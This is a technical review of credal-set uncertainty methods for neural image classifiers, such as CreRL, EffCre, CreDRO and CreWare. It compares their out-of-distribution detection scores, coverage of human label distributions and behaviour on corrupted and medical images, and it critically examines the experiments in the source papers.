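| Credal wrapper | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 89.0 |

The rebuilt method does worse than the deep ensemble on four of the five foreign datasets, by 1.5 to 4.1 points, and better on Fashion-MNIST, by 0.6 points.

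### What weak members do to a credal set

A credal set grows when its members disagree, whatever the reason. Well-trained networks mostly agree on familiar images, so disagreement is a useful warning that an image is unfamiliar. Poorly trained networks make more mistakes on familiar images, and these mistakes enlarge the set just as an unfamiliar image would. If errors were independent, at least one of 20 networks with 94.3% accuracy would be wrong on 69% of familiar images, and with 87.2% accuracy on 94% of them. Real networks share many mistakes, so the true percentages are much lower, but more errors still mean more false alarms.

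The measurements by Löhr and colleagues agree with this. On familiar CIFAR-10 images, the rebuilt method's class probabilities span an average range of 0.129 per class, compared with 0.037 for the wrapper. This greater disagreement on familiar images makes foreign images harder to detect. Choosing a different uncertainty measure can't fully fix the problem, because mutual information and the entropy difference are both computed from the same unreliable predictions. Discarding outliers does not help much either when most of the members are weak.

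The problem was worse on ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Four of the 20 Bayesian members had an accuracy of 45.3%, exactly what a network gets by always giving one particular answer. Ordinary members reached about 65%. Members like these four probably learned nothing about the individual sentences, and a set that includes them reflects failed training more than the input.

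In the label-noise experiments with CreDRO, the wrapper lost about 0.9 points of AUROC against CIFAR-100 for every point of accuracy it lost. At that rate, Bayesian members this inaccurate would trail the wrapper by about six points, but they trail it by 3.6. Their disagreement may therefore carry some signal that their errors partly hide. Better-trained members would test the idea more fairly, and CBDL does much better on ImageNet in the probly benchmark, where training starts from pretrained weights.

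## Relative-likelihood methods: keeping every model that fits the data well enough

The poorly trained members of the rebuilt CBDL made its credal sets wide even on familiar images. Relative-likelihood methods admit only models that fit the training data nearly as well as the best one. Unlike CBDL, they don't require the user to choose priors. One research group in Munich has published several versions for neural networks. The first, CreRL, trains an ensemble, while the later EffCre perturbs the outputs of a single trained network.

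### The rule and its threshold

The likelihood of a model h is the probability it gives to all the training labels together:

L(h) = p(y₁ | x₁, h) · p(y₂ | x₂, h) · … · p(y_N | x_N, h)

The relative likelihood compares this with the best model:

γ(h) = L(h) / L(best model)

The user picks a threshold α between 0 and 1 and keeps every model h whose relative likelihood γ(h) is at least α. For a new image, the credal set consists of these models' predictions.

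Löhr and colleagues illustrate the rule with ten tosses of a fair coin, for which the best estimate of the probability of heads is 0.6. That means six heads, and the likelihood of 0.6 is 0.6⁶ · 0.4⁴, or about 0.00119. The true value, 0.5, has a likelihood of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098, so its relative likelihood is 0.82. With α at 0.9 the set misses the truth, and with α at 0.8 it contains it:

| Threshold α | Probabilities of heads in the set | Contains 0.5 | Approximate confidence level |
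|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 only | no | – |
| 0.9 | 0.528 to 0.669 | no | 35% |
| 0.8 | 0.495 to 0.699 | yes | 50% |
| 0.15 | 0.302 to 0.853 | yes | 95% |

A lower threshold makes the set more likely to contain the truth, but also larger and less informative. The percentages in the last column come from a 1938 theorem by Samuel Wilks, which *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* cites to interpret the models above the threshold as a confidence region. Deep networks with more weights than training images do not meet the theorem's regularity conditions, so these percentages apply to the coin but not to an image classifier.

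### How CreRL approximates the set

Nobody can search all possible networks for the ones above the threshold. An ordinary ensemble is a poor sample of them, because its members all train to the end and cluster around the best fit. CreRL spreads its members out on purpose:

1. Train one network in the usual way and treat its likelihood as the highest attainable.
2. Give each remaining member its own target, in equal steps from α towards 1.
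3. Start each of these members with a strong bias towards one class.
4. Stop training a member when its relative likelihood reaches its target.
5. Take the lowest and highest predicted probability of each class as the interval credal set.

With five members and α at 0.8, for example, four members stop at 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, and the fifth is the best network.

Löhr and colleagues' biased start, ToBias, sets one class's bias term in the last layer to β = 100, so before training the network gives that class a probability of practically 1 for every image. The chosen class rotates across ensemble members, so an ensemble of twenty covers all ten CIFAR-10 classes about twice.

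This step is used because ordinary untrained networks all predict something close to the uniform distribution. Their credal set is therefore small and its epistemic uncertainty is low, although the networks have learned nothing. With the biased start, the set initially contains every possible distribution and shrinks as the members learn.

Löhr and colleagues tested this step in an ablation that varied β from 5 to 500. A higher β made the sets more likely to contain the true label distribution. At β = 500, some members seemed unable to reach their targets, and the sets for high α became larger than those for low α. The ablation used only ChaosNLI, the sentence-pair collection, and did not test whether the biased start helps OOD detection. In a second ablation, also on ChaosNLI, adding members beyond about 20 changed little.

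### Detection scores at each threshold

The OOD tests used ensembles of 20 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set-up that the CreDRO experiments later copied. Löhr and colleagues scored 10,000 images from each dataset by the entropy difference. The baselines were the credal wrapper, credal ensembling, the rebuilt CBDL and their own version of CreDE. They left out Bayesian methods because coverage, one of their other measures, is not well defined for those methods, but this reason does not apply to AUROC. They also left out a plain deep ensemble.

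The table gives AUROC × 100 for every α, with the accuracy of the weakest member on the CIFAR-10 test images:

| α | SVHN | Places365 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet | Weakest member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 94.8 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 93.3% |
| 0.95 | 91.7 | 91.0 | 90.1 | 94.5 | 87.8 | 89.8% |
| 0.9 | 91.8 | 90.7 | 89.6 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 88.6% |
| 0.8 | 90.6 | 89.4 | 88.4 | 93.6 | 86.5 | 86.0% |
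| 0.6 | 86.2 | 87.4 | 85.2 | 89.3 | 83.7 | 79.2% |
| 0.4 | 73.9 | 82.1 | 79.6 | 81.5 | 78.8 | 71.1% |
| 0.2 | 58.2 | 73.6 | 70.0 | 67.6 | 69.8 | 49.0% |
| *Credal wrapper* | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 89.0 | 94.1% |

The best threshold α is 1 on all five datasets, and scores almost always fall as α decreases. Löhr and colleagues explain that a low α admits weaker models, which disagree on both familiar and unfamiliar images. The rebuilt CBDL had the same problem.

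The difference in scores between α = 0.95 and α = 1 may have another cause. The best network is the first member of every ensemble, so its accuracy should be the same in each. It is 93.5% for every α below 1 but 94.3% for α = 1. This suggests that the α = 1 ensemble, which has the highest scores, came from a separate training run.

The accuracies also show that the threshold has a different meaning here than in the coin example. Taken literally, α = 0.2 allows a member's total log-likelihood over all 50,000 training images to be at most 1.6 units below that of the best network. Misclassifying an image lowers the log-likelihood by at least 0.69 units, so a member could misclassify only two images that the best network gets right with near certainty. Yet one member of that ensemble classifies 49% of the test images correctly. The implementation almost certainly compares the average log-likelihood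 per image, which would allow a loss of 1.6 units on every image. A network at 0.95 on that scale would have a relative likelihood over the whole dataset of 0.95 to the power of 50,000, or about 10⁻¹¹¹⁴. The threshold therefore no longer corresponds to a confidence region, and α instead controls how early the members stop training.

### What produces the gain when the threshold is 1

At α = 1, the rule keeps only models that fit as well as the best one. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* proves that the credal set then shrinks to the best model's prediction, provided that all best models agree on it. The exact method would then have an AUROC of only 50, while CreRL scores between 88.9 and 95.7 at the same setting.

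If a large network has many weight settings that fit the training data equally well, the set at α = 1 would contain all of their predictions. CreRL could then be defended as a way of sampling them, but an ordinary deep ensemble also samples them by training several networks from different random starts.

At this setting, CreRL is an ensemble of twenty networks with a biased start, trained to roughly the same fit and read as class intervals. The credal wrapper is the same method without the biased start. In these experiments it has the same architecture, training schedule and number of members as CreRL, so it serves as a rough control. CreRL is ahead by 0.5 points on Fashion-MNIST and 0.2 on Places365, level on CIFAR-100, and behind by 0.1 on ImageNet and 0.9 on SVHN. Averaged over the five datasets, the two differ by less than 0.1 points.

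The biased start seems to change the networks. On familiar CIFAR-10 images, CreRL's intervals average 0.050 wide, against 0.037 for the wrapper, and the members that start with a bias average 93.5% accuracy, against 94.3%. More disagreement might have helped detection if the members had been equally accurate, but on these figures the extra spread and errors roughly cancel out.

The interval reading is also the more likely source of CreRL's lead over the deep ensemble in the CreDRO paper, because the wrapper has much the same lead. CreRL's lead was between 1.0 and 2.8 points on three datasets and zero on the other two. In the same paper, Wang and colleagues describe CreRL as mainly capturing the disagreement that comes from random starts. Löhr and colleagues do not report an experiment with α = 1 and no biased start in the same training run, which would test this directly.

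### Covering human label distributions

CreRL is better at the task Löhr and colleagues mainly designed it for, which is to let the user trade coverage against set size. Coverage is the share of test inputs for which the distribution of human labels lies inside the credal set, and efficiency is 1 minus the average width of the class intervals, so a higher value means smaller sets. On ChaosNLI, which has 100 human judgements per sentence pair, lowering α from 1 to 0.2 raises coverage from 25% to 85% and reduces efficiency from 0.76 to 0.31. On CIFAR-10H, coverage rises from 50% to 75% and efficiency falls from 0.95 to 0.77. The wrapper offers only one fixed combination per dataset, 45% at 0.61 on ChaosNLI and 45% at 0.96 on CIFAR-10H. Credal ensembling can be adjusted, but its coverage on ChaosNLI never exceeds 30%. The wrapper's result on ChaosNLI lies on CreRL's own curve, so at that point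 the advantage is the freedom to choose and not a better trade. (On a third dataset, 310 MRI scans with two quality grades, the wrapper's members classify fewer than half of the scans correctly, which makes the comparison hard to use.)

The threshold that detects foreign images best gives the lowest coverage, so this flexibility does not extend to detection. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) tests a version of the method on selective prediction. This version is built on vision transformers and uses the convex hull instead of intervals.

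### EffCre: shifting the outputs of one network

CreRL has to train every member of its ensemble. EffCre, the method of *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, uses the same likelihood rule but starts from one trained network. It computes how far that network's predicted probabilities can shift before their likelihood on the training data falls too low.

EffCre adds a constant t to the network's score z for one class k, before the softmax and for all training images at once. The further t moves from its best value, the worse the shifted network fits the training labels. A small optimisation finds the lowest and the highest t at which the relative likelihood is still at least α. CIFAR-10 needs twenty such optimisations, two for each class, and the results then apply to every future image. The class's lower and upper probabilities for a new image are its softmax probabilities after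 the two shifts:

p_k(t) = exp(z_k + t) / (exp(z_k + t) + Σ exp(z_j)), with the sum over the other classes j

Shifting all the classes together would explore more alternatives but make finding the lower bounds a much harder optimisation problem, so the experiments shift one class at a time.

Adding t to a class's score multiplies its odds by exp(t). If the allowed shifts run from −2 to +2, a class with a probability of 0.5 gets an interval from 0.12 to 0.88, and a class with a probability of 0.99 gets one from 0.93 to 0.999. The calculation uses only the original probability and the two shift limits, so two images with the same softmax output always get the same credal set. The blurred cat or dog and the tractor from the first section, both at 0.5, would be rated equally uncertain.

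EffCre therefore inherits the overconfidence of the network it starts from. In one example from the paper, BiomedCLIP, a model trained on captioned biomedical images, misclassifies a melanoma with high confidence, and EffCre reports low uncertainty.

On CIFAR-10H, EffCre trades off coverage and efficiency better than CreRL at high coverage and about as well at medium coverage. It also beats the wrapper, CreDE and the rebuilt CBDL there. On ChaosNLI, it matches CreRL at high coverage and credal ensembling at low coverage, so one method reaches both high and low coverage. These are good results for a method that needs no extra training.

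### Detection scores against training time

The OOD experiments test ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 on the same five foreign datasets. EffCre also does best at α = 1, but its scores fall faster than CreRL's as α decreases. Against CIFAR-100, for example, its AUROC is 86.8 at α = 1, 85.4 at 0.95, 72.0 at 0.8 and 33.5 at 0.4. The score at 0.4 is worse than guessing, meaning that familiar images tend to get higher uncertainty than foreign ones.

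In theory, α = 1 should leave EffCre with a single distribution too. Its intervals probably keep some width because training does not bring the class scores exactly to their best values, so a narrow range of shifts fits the data at least as well as no shift. The numerical solver may also widen them slightly. AUROC depends only on how the intervals rank, however narrow they are, and for very small shifts the softmax probabilities determine that ranking almost entirely.

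The next table compares EffCre with ensembles of ten networks and with two non-credal methods that need only one. Evidential deep learning (EDL) trains a network with a special loss to output an amount of evidence for each class. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) fits a Gaussian for each class to the network's internal representations of the training images and treats an input as foreign if its representation lies in a region of low density.

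| Method | Networks | Training time (minutes) | SVHN | Places365 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EffCre, α = 1 | 1 | 36 | 89.4 | 88.6 | 86.8 | 93.3 | 84.4 |
| EDL | 1 | – | 93.8 | 88.9 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 86.6 |
| DDU | 1 | – | 97.3 | 96.9 | 87.3 | 89.2 | 96.9 |
| CreRL, α = 0.95 | 10 | 211 | 92.1 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 94.0 | 87.2 |
| Credal wrapper | 10 | 356 | 95.3 | 91.1 | 91.2 | 94.8 | 88.6 |
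| Credal ensembling | 10 | 356 | 94.9 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 94.1 | 88.3 |
| CreDE | 10 | 417 | 94.4 | 91.5 | 90.8 | 94.9 | 88.1 |
| Rebuilt CBDL | 10 | 497 | 88.0 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 88.6 | 83.8 |

EffCre needs a tenth of the wrapper's training time and beats the rebuilt CBDL on all five datasets, but it trails the wrapper by 1.5 to 5.9 points. The paper calls the ensembles' advantage slight, although the ensembles, apart from the rebuilt CBDL, are mostly within a point or two of one another. With CIFAR-100 as the source of unfamiliar images, EffCre wrongly ranks 13.2% of the pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images, compared with 8.8% for the wrapper.

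CreRL appears here at α = 0.95, but its best detection scores come from a different setting. At 0.95 it trains about 40% faster than the wrapper because its members stop training early. At α = 1 they would have to match the best network's fit, so most of this speedup would probably disappear.

Among the other single networks, EDL roughly matches EffCre on Places365 and beats it on the other datasets. However, EDL needs retraining, while EffCre works on any trained network. DDU needed no retraining either, since it ran on the same trained ResNet-18, and it outscores every ensemble in the table on SVHN, Places365 and ImageNet. It does much worse on Fashion-MNIST, where EffCre is 4.1 points ahead. The paper argues that DDU measures how familiar an input is, not how uncertain the predicted probabilities are, so it is unclear how a decision-maker should use its score. That is a fair objection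 to using DDU for decisions, but OOD detection is itself a test of how familiar an input is.

The comparison does not include the entropy of the single network's softmax output as a baseline. EffCre computes its score from that same output, so this baseline would show whether the credal set improves detection.

The stronger argument for EffCre is that it works where retraining is impossible. The group applied it to TabPFN, a pretrained transformer for tables, and to CLIP, which matches images with text. CLIP's training data are not public, so they measured the likelihood on CIFAR-10's training images instead. With TabPFN, they used the uncertainty score to choose which examples to label next, and accuracy rose faster than with random choices. Lowering α below 0.8 made the choices worse, because nearly every example then looked uncertain.

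The group's most recent variant, CreWare, also needs only one network, but it bases plausibility on the training examples nearest to the input, so its credal sets can widen where there are few examples nearby.

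## Corrupted images, unseen hospitals and blood cells: tests under shifted data

Most of the unfamiliar images in the earlier tests belonged to none of the networks' classes. The next experiments use images from the classes the networks were trained on, but corrupt them or take them from another hospital's scanner. Because every test image still has a correct label, it is possible to check whether an uncertainty score rises on changed images and, separately, whether it rises on images the classifier gets wrong.

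The answers can differ. Suppose a classifier gets 94% of clean images right and 92% of the same images in light fog. A score that flagged every mistake and nothing else would hardly separate foggy images from clean ones. Counting ties as half, it would reach

AUROC = (1 + error rate on changed images − error rate on clean images) / 2

which is 0.51 here. To do much better, a score has to rise on foggy images that the classifier gets right, and a user may not want that.

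### Fifteen kinds of damage to CIFAR images

In the credal wrapper experiments, Wang and colleagues treated the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C as out-of-distribution data against the clean test images, and averaged the AUROC over the fifteen corruption types at each of the five severity levels. They tested five-member ensembles and two variational networks. The wrapper's class probability intervals separated corrupted images from clean ones better than mutual information did on all five architectures. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues found the same for total uncertainty, where the highest entropy in the credal set outperformed the entropy of the averaged prediction.

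The VGG16 and ResNet-18 models had surprisingly low accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, 22% to 27%, compared with around 70% for ordinary networks. These figures are averages over all five levels of corruption, including damage that is barely visible. A model with an average of 25% that still got 85% right at the mildest level would average only 10% at the other four, which is no better than guessing. So either accuracy collapsed at the second level or the networks were already failing on almost clean images. A difference in how the clean and damaged images were preprocessed could cause this, though the paper does not discuss one.

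At such low accuracy, detecting damaged images is nearly the same task as detecting mistakes. The VGG16 ensemble is 93.6% accurate on clean images and 24.8% accurate on damaged ones, so a score that flagged only its mistakes would separate the two sets with an AUROC of 0.84. The wrapper's lead here is therefore weak evidence that it would also lead when damage is mild and most answers are still correct.

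The same caution applies to the wrapper's predictions on damaged images. Besides a lower calibration error, Wang and colleagues report a lower negative log-likelihood for the intersection probability than for the plain average. This score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class, so it punishes confident mistakes heavily. Take the earlier example of four members that return (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and a fifth that returns (0.40, 0.50, 0.10):

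| True class | Loss with the average | Loss with the intersection probability |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Second | 2.23 | 1.37 |

If only these two classes are possible, the intersection probability has the lower expected loss when the second class is right more than about 21% of the time. Networks that are wrong three times out of four are far above that threshold.

Wang and colleagues tested CreDRO by fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs and training a wide residual network from scratch on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs. They compared it with the other two methods that train on hard examples, CreDE and EN-DRO. EN-DRO uses CreDRO's own members but scores them by mutual information. Averaged over 15 runs, CreDRO detected damaged images better than both on CIFAR-10-C and better than EN-DRO on CIFAR-100-C. The experiment shows the gain from treating the members'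 predictions as intervals, but it doesn't show the gain from training the members on hard examples, because it includes neither an ordinary deep ensemble nor the credal wrapper.

On CIFAR-100-C the scores did not rise steadily with severity. Wang and colleagues partly blame the severity levels, which were judged by humans, but the entropy difference may also contribute. With two classes, a probability interval from 0.79 to 0.99 gives an entropy difference of 0.66 bits, while the equally wide interval from 0.40 to 0.60 gives only 0.03. If mild damage lowers the confidence of only some ensemble members and severe damage leaves all of them with low confidence, the measured epistemic uncertainty can fall as the image gets worse.

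CreDE has no result on CIFAR-100-C. Its intervals were about ten times narrower than CreDRO's, and the numerical search for the highest and lowest entropy had trouble with such a small set. Wang and colleagues could have used the average interval width as the score instead, since it needs no search and they had already computed it for these images. Long training, suggested earlier as the reason for CreDE's very narrow intervals on CIFAR-10, may also explain this failure. The intervals were wide enough to score after 20 epochs of fine-tuning but not after 200 epochs of training from scratch. The architecture and the number of classes also changed, so this is only weak evidence for that explanation.

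### Tumour slides from other hospitals

The CreDRO paper also has a test on a shift that nobody simulated. Camelyon17 is a collection of microscope slides of breast lymph nodes from five medical centres in the Netherlands, in which doctors have marked the areas that contain metastases. Software cuts the slides into small tiles, and the classifier must decide whether each tile contains tumour. Wang and colleagues divided the data by centre, so that the test tiles came from scanners the networks had never seen:

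| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres | 0, 1 and 3 | 0, 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 |
| Scanner maker | 3DHistech | 3DHistech | Philips, Hamamatsu |
| Tiles | 383,406 | 110,561 | 255,968 |

The deep ensemble, CreDRO and CreDE each had five ResNet-34 members, and the whole experiment was repeated five times. The quarter of a million test tiles provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because tiles from one slide share the same staining and patient. The annotated collection has only 50 slides, and about 20 of them supplied the test tiles if the centres contributed equally.

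With two classes, a credal set is a single probability interval, and here Wang and colleagues used the width of that interval instead of the entropy difference. They then drew accuracy-rejection curves, which test whether the uncertainty score is higher on wrong answers. A score that rose equally on every tile from a new scanner would leave the curve flat.

CreDRO had the largest area under the curve, ahead of the deep ensemble. CreDE's accuracy fell as more tiles were rejected, so its predictions were right more often on the tiles it rated most uncertain than on the ones it kept. If a hospital had sent those uncertain tiles to a pathologist, CreDE's predictions on the remaining tiles would have been less accurate than if the hospital had chosen which tiles to send at random.

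Wang and colleagues also plotted the normalised curve, which corrects for differences in base accuracy by showing the share of the possible improvement each classifier achieves. If rejecting some tiles lifts one classifier from 90% to 94% and another from 80% to 88%, both score 0.4, because each has made 40% of its possible gain. A classifier that drops from 90% to 88% scores −0.2. CreDRO was still best on this curve.

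The normalisation does not fully remove the influence of base accuracy. A classifier that makes more mistakes has to reject more tiles before it reaches 100% accuracy, even if its uncertainty score ranks every mistake first. With such a perfect score, the normalised area is 0.975 for a classifier that starts at 95% accuracy and 0.893 for one that starts at 80%. The more accurate classifier therefore keeps some advantage, and on CIFAR-10 that was CreDRO.

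The test did not include the credal wrapper or EN-DRO as baselines, so it is unclear whether CreDRO's lead came from training on hard examples or from using the interval width. The theory behind the training doesn't quite cover this case, because reweighting 3DHistech tiles cannot produce a Philips tile. Wang and colleagues also scored the ensemble only by its epistemic uncertainty, although the entropy of its averaged prediction is the more natural score for rejecting doubtful tiles.

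Wang and colleagues add that CreDE's uncertainty was low overall on these tiles and hardly differed between right and wrong answers. One possible reason is that CreDE averages its members' intervals, so disagreement between members about a Philips tile does not widen the final interval. The final interval widens only if the individual networks have learned to predict wide intervals for such tiles, and their training data included no Philips tiles.

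### Blood cells under a damaged microscope

The October 2026 experiments in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* measure the size of credal sets, defined as the average width of a set's class intervals. The Munich group behind CreRL and EffCre trained ResNet-18 networks on BloodMNIST, a set of small colour photographs of blood cells from the medical image collection MedMNIST. They then tested the networks on copies of the images with eleven kinds of damage at five levels.

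As the images became more corrupted, accuracy fell sharply, but the credal sets of all six existing methods (the credal wrapper, credal ensembling, CBDL, CreDRO, CreRL and EffCre) widened only slightly. This was true even of CreDRO, whose training is meant to anticipate shifted test data. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10-C.

This is consistent with CreDRO's good AUROC on corrupted CIFAR images, because even a tiny increase in the scores is enough for a high AUROC if it is consistent. The size of the increase matters to someone who reads the set as a range of plausible probabilities. If accuracy drops steeply and the set stays almost as narrow, the set is overconfident, even if a detector with a well-chosen threshold could still use it.

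The group's explanation is that the width of the older sets depends on how the networks were trained, not on the image. Ensemble members that learned from the same data can agree on a wrong answer for a damaged cell, and any formula applied to their predictions will then give low epistemic uncertainty. EffCre has the same problem when its single network is confident.

### CreWare: counting the training examples nearby

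CreWare, the group's own single-network method, works in five steps:

1. Run every training image through the network and store its embedding, the list of numbers (512 for a ResNet-18) that the network computes just before its last layer.
2. Compute the embedding of the new image and find the 200 nearest stored ones.
3. Give each neighbour a weight of exp(−d² / 2σ²), where d is its distance. The weight is 1 at distance zero and falls quickly further away.
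4. Add up the weights for each class. These sums are the evidence for the classes, and their shares of the total evidence e form a local estimate p̂ of the class probabilities.
5. Keep every distribution p that explains this evidence nearly as well as p̂ does.

The last step is the relative-likelihood rule from CreRL, applied to the neighbourhood of one image instead of the whole training set. It treats the evidence like a number of coin tosses, so little evidence leaves many distributions plausible. With a threshold α, the rule keeps every p for which

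KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ ln(1/α) / e

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they differ. The method then takes the lowest and highest probability of each class as its interval.

The constant σ is 0.55 times the typical spacing of the training images, meaning the median distance from a training embedding to its nearest neighbour. (The method first rescales the embeddings so that no direction dominates the distances.) Suppose that all 200 neighbours belong to one class and lie at the same distance. With α at 0.95, the group's setting, the intervals come out as follows:

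| Distance, in typical spacings | Total evidence | Interval for the neighbours' class | Interval for every other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.3 | 0.999 to 1 | 0 to 0.001 |
| 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.99 to 1 | 0 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.83 to 1 | 0 to 0.17 |
| 2.5 | 0.007 | 0.0004 to 1 | 0 to 0.9996 |

The local estimate is the same in all four rows, with probability 1 on the neighbours' class, but the set grows from almost a point to almost every possible distribution. Most of this growth happens between 1.5 and 2.5 typical spacings. The set does not depend on the softmax output, so an overconfident last layer cannot make it narrow. But if the network maps a damaged cell close to healthy training examples of the wrong class, CreWare returns a narrow set around the wrong answer. The group names this dependence on the embeddings as a limitation.

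On the damaged blood cells and on CIFAR-10-C, CreWare's sets grew substantially as accuracy fell, a clear improvement over the older sets. This shows that the sets respond to changed images, but not that the wider sets belong to the images the network gets wrong. The paper plots average set size and average accuracy for each level of damage, and those averages would look the same if the wide sets within a level belonged to the images the network got right. An accuracy-rejection curve on the damaged cells would test this, but the paper doesn't include one.

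CreWare also did best at detecting foreign images. The group trained on CIFAR-10 and used ten members for the ensemble methods. AUROC × 100:

| Method | Networks | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CreWare | 1 | 93.1 | 92.9 | 98.0 | 94.1 |
| Credal wrapper | 10 | 91.8 | 91.2 | 97.1 | 92.0 |
| CreDRO | 10 | 91.8 | 91.1 | 97.2 | 92.0 |
| EffCre | 1 | 85.9 | 85.7 | 91.1 | 87.1 |

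CreWare outperforms the best ensemble by 0.8 to 2.1 points with about a tenth of the training compute. The comparison omits other methods that measure distance or density in the embedding space, such as DDU from the EffCre experiments, so it is unclear how much of CreWare's lead comes from the credal set and how much from the distances.

The table is also relevant to the doubts about CreDRO. In the CreDRO paper, CreDRO with ten members beat the wrapper by 1.0 points against CIFAR-100 and 2.4 against SVHN. In this re-implementation, which trains both methods on the same schedule, their scores differ by at most 0.1 points on all four datasets.

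### Blood cells against other medical images

The group repeated the detection test with the blood-cell networks and six other MedMNIST datasets as foreign images. The paper labels these scores AUROC and concludes that many methods did worse than random:

| Foreign images | Share of foreign images | CreRL | Credal wrapper | CreWare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.773 | 0.906 |
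| Kidney tissue | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.440 | 0.999 |
| Skin lesions | 0.370 | 0.288 | 0.637 | 0.962 |
| Retinal cross-sections | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.180 | 0.998 |
| Retinal photographs | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.067 | 0.995 |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.044 | 0.043 | 0.025 | 0.983 |

The second column, which is not from the paper, gives the share of foreign images when all 3,421 blood-cell test images are combined with each foreign test set, cut down to 3,421 images where it is larger. CreRL's scores match this share almost exactly in four of the six rows. Unlike AUROC, average precision depends on this share. It summarises how many of the flagged images are really foreign, and for an uninformative score it equals the share of foreign images.

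Most of these scores are therefore probably average precision on unequal test sets, although the paper describes balanced ones. If so, CreRL's 0.043 on breast ultrasound is at the level of guessing, not an almost perfectly reversed ranking. The CBDL scores must be something else, since its 0.001 on breast ultrasound is below the minimum possible average precision for test sets of these sizes. The conclusion still holds in a weaker form. Under either reading, the wrapper scores below guessing on four of the six datasets, so its members disagree less about a retina than about a blood cell. CreWare is far ahead on all six.

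### What wider sets do for the worst losses

A last group of experiments tests whether wider sets lead to better decisions. It measures the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst cases, for example the worst 5%. The decision rule picks the prediction with the smallest expected loss above a threshold under the least favourable distribution in the credal set. The rule hedges by moving predictions towards even odds. If the true probabilities of two classes are known to be 0.8 and 0.2, and only log-losses above 0.5 count, the best prediction is about 0.61 and 0.39. A wide credal set pushes the prediction even closer to even odds.

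On corrupted images of colon tissue, CreWare with this rule matched or beat both the two training methods designed to reduce CVaR and the credal wrapper with the same rule. Its lead grew with the severity of the corruption. Its average loss was slightly higher than the baselines' under mild corruption and lower under severe corruption.

Hedging alone explains part of this. The tissue images have nine classes, so a prediction that ignores the image and gives each class 1/9 has a log-loss and a CVaR of 2.20, however damaged the images are. One confident mistake that gives the right class a probability of 0.001 has a log-loss of 6.91. The group checked for this effect by including the uniform prediction and by lowering α, which makes CreWare's predictions uniform. The uniform predictions did well on CVaR and badly on average loss. With the Brier score, a loss that cannot exceed 2, CreWare's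 lead no longer grew much with severity. The average loss on severely damaged images is better evidence, because a method cannot do best on it just by avoiding extreme values.

The group also simulated a triage problem in which the training data included only about 6 of 120 septic patients with unusual symptoms. Sending a septic patient home cost 20, and appropriate care cost at most 2. A network that minimised expected cost had a CVaR of 10.2 and a mean cost of 1.63, while CreWare with the decision rule had a CVaR of 6.7 and a mean cost of 1.97. Applying the same rule to the wrapper's sets also lowered the worst costs, but its mean cost was roughly three times the network's because it sent nearly everyone to intensive care. With 30 of the unusual patients in training instead of 6, the wrapper and CreWare had nearly equal CVaRs of 6.36 and 6.49.

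## The 2026 probly benchmark of 23 methods

Most of the comparisons so far were run by the inventors of one of the competing methods, who chose the data and the baselines. The credal wrapper experiments included neither MC dropout nor a Laplace approximation, and the CreRL experiments left out a plain deep ensemble. In November 2026 Hofman and colleagues published a benchmark that runs all of these methods on the same architectures and test images. It accompanies their Python package probly, which converts an ordinary classifier into any of several dozen uncertainty-aware versions. The ImageNet results cover 23 methods besides an ordinary single network, and the CIFAR-10 results cover 26.

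The benchmark is not fully independent either. Its ten authors include all five inventors of EffCre and three of the four inventors of CreRL. EffCre ranks near the bottom of both tables, so favouritism is not the obvious concern. But the authors took the settings for CreRL and credal ensembling from their own earlier tests on CIFAR-10. Löhr and colleagues had found that CreRL detects foreign images best at a threshold of 1, and credal ensembling when it discards no members. The benchmark uses both settings, partly on the same foreign datasets, which may slightly raise the two methods' CIFAR-10 scores. This does not affect the ImageNet scores.

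### Networks, settings and scores

For CIFAR-10, Hofman and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch for 200 epochs. For ImageNet, they took a ResNet-50 pretrained on its thousand classes and fine-tuned it for 20 epochs. They ran the rejection and OOD tests with three random seeds, and the active-learning tests five times on CIFAR-10 and ten times on tabular data. They estimate that the experiments used about 1,500 GPU hours in total.

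The members of each ImageNet ensemble in the benchmark start from the same pretrained weights, as in the wrapper's own ImageNet experiment, so they are probably less diverse than members trained from scratch.

| Method | Networks trained | Passes per test image | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 10 | 10 | averaged prediction |
| MC dropout | 1 | 100 | half of the units off |
| Variational network | 1 | 100 | independent Gaussian for each weight |
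| Credal wrapper | the ensemble's 10 | 10 | class intervals |
| Credal ensembling | 10 | 10 | convex hull, no member discarded |
| CreBNN | 10 | 200 | ten priors, 20 draws per network |
| CreRL | 10 | 10 | threshold 1, biased start |
| EffCre | 1 | 1 | threshold 0.5 |

The paper's list of settings omits the Laplace approximation and CreNet, although Hofman and colleagues state that their code repository holds every configuration. Readers cannot tell from the paper alone whether the Laplace version covers the whole network or only its last layer.

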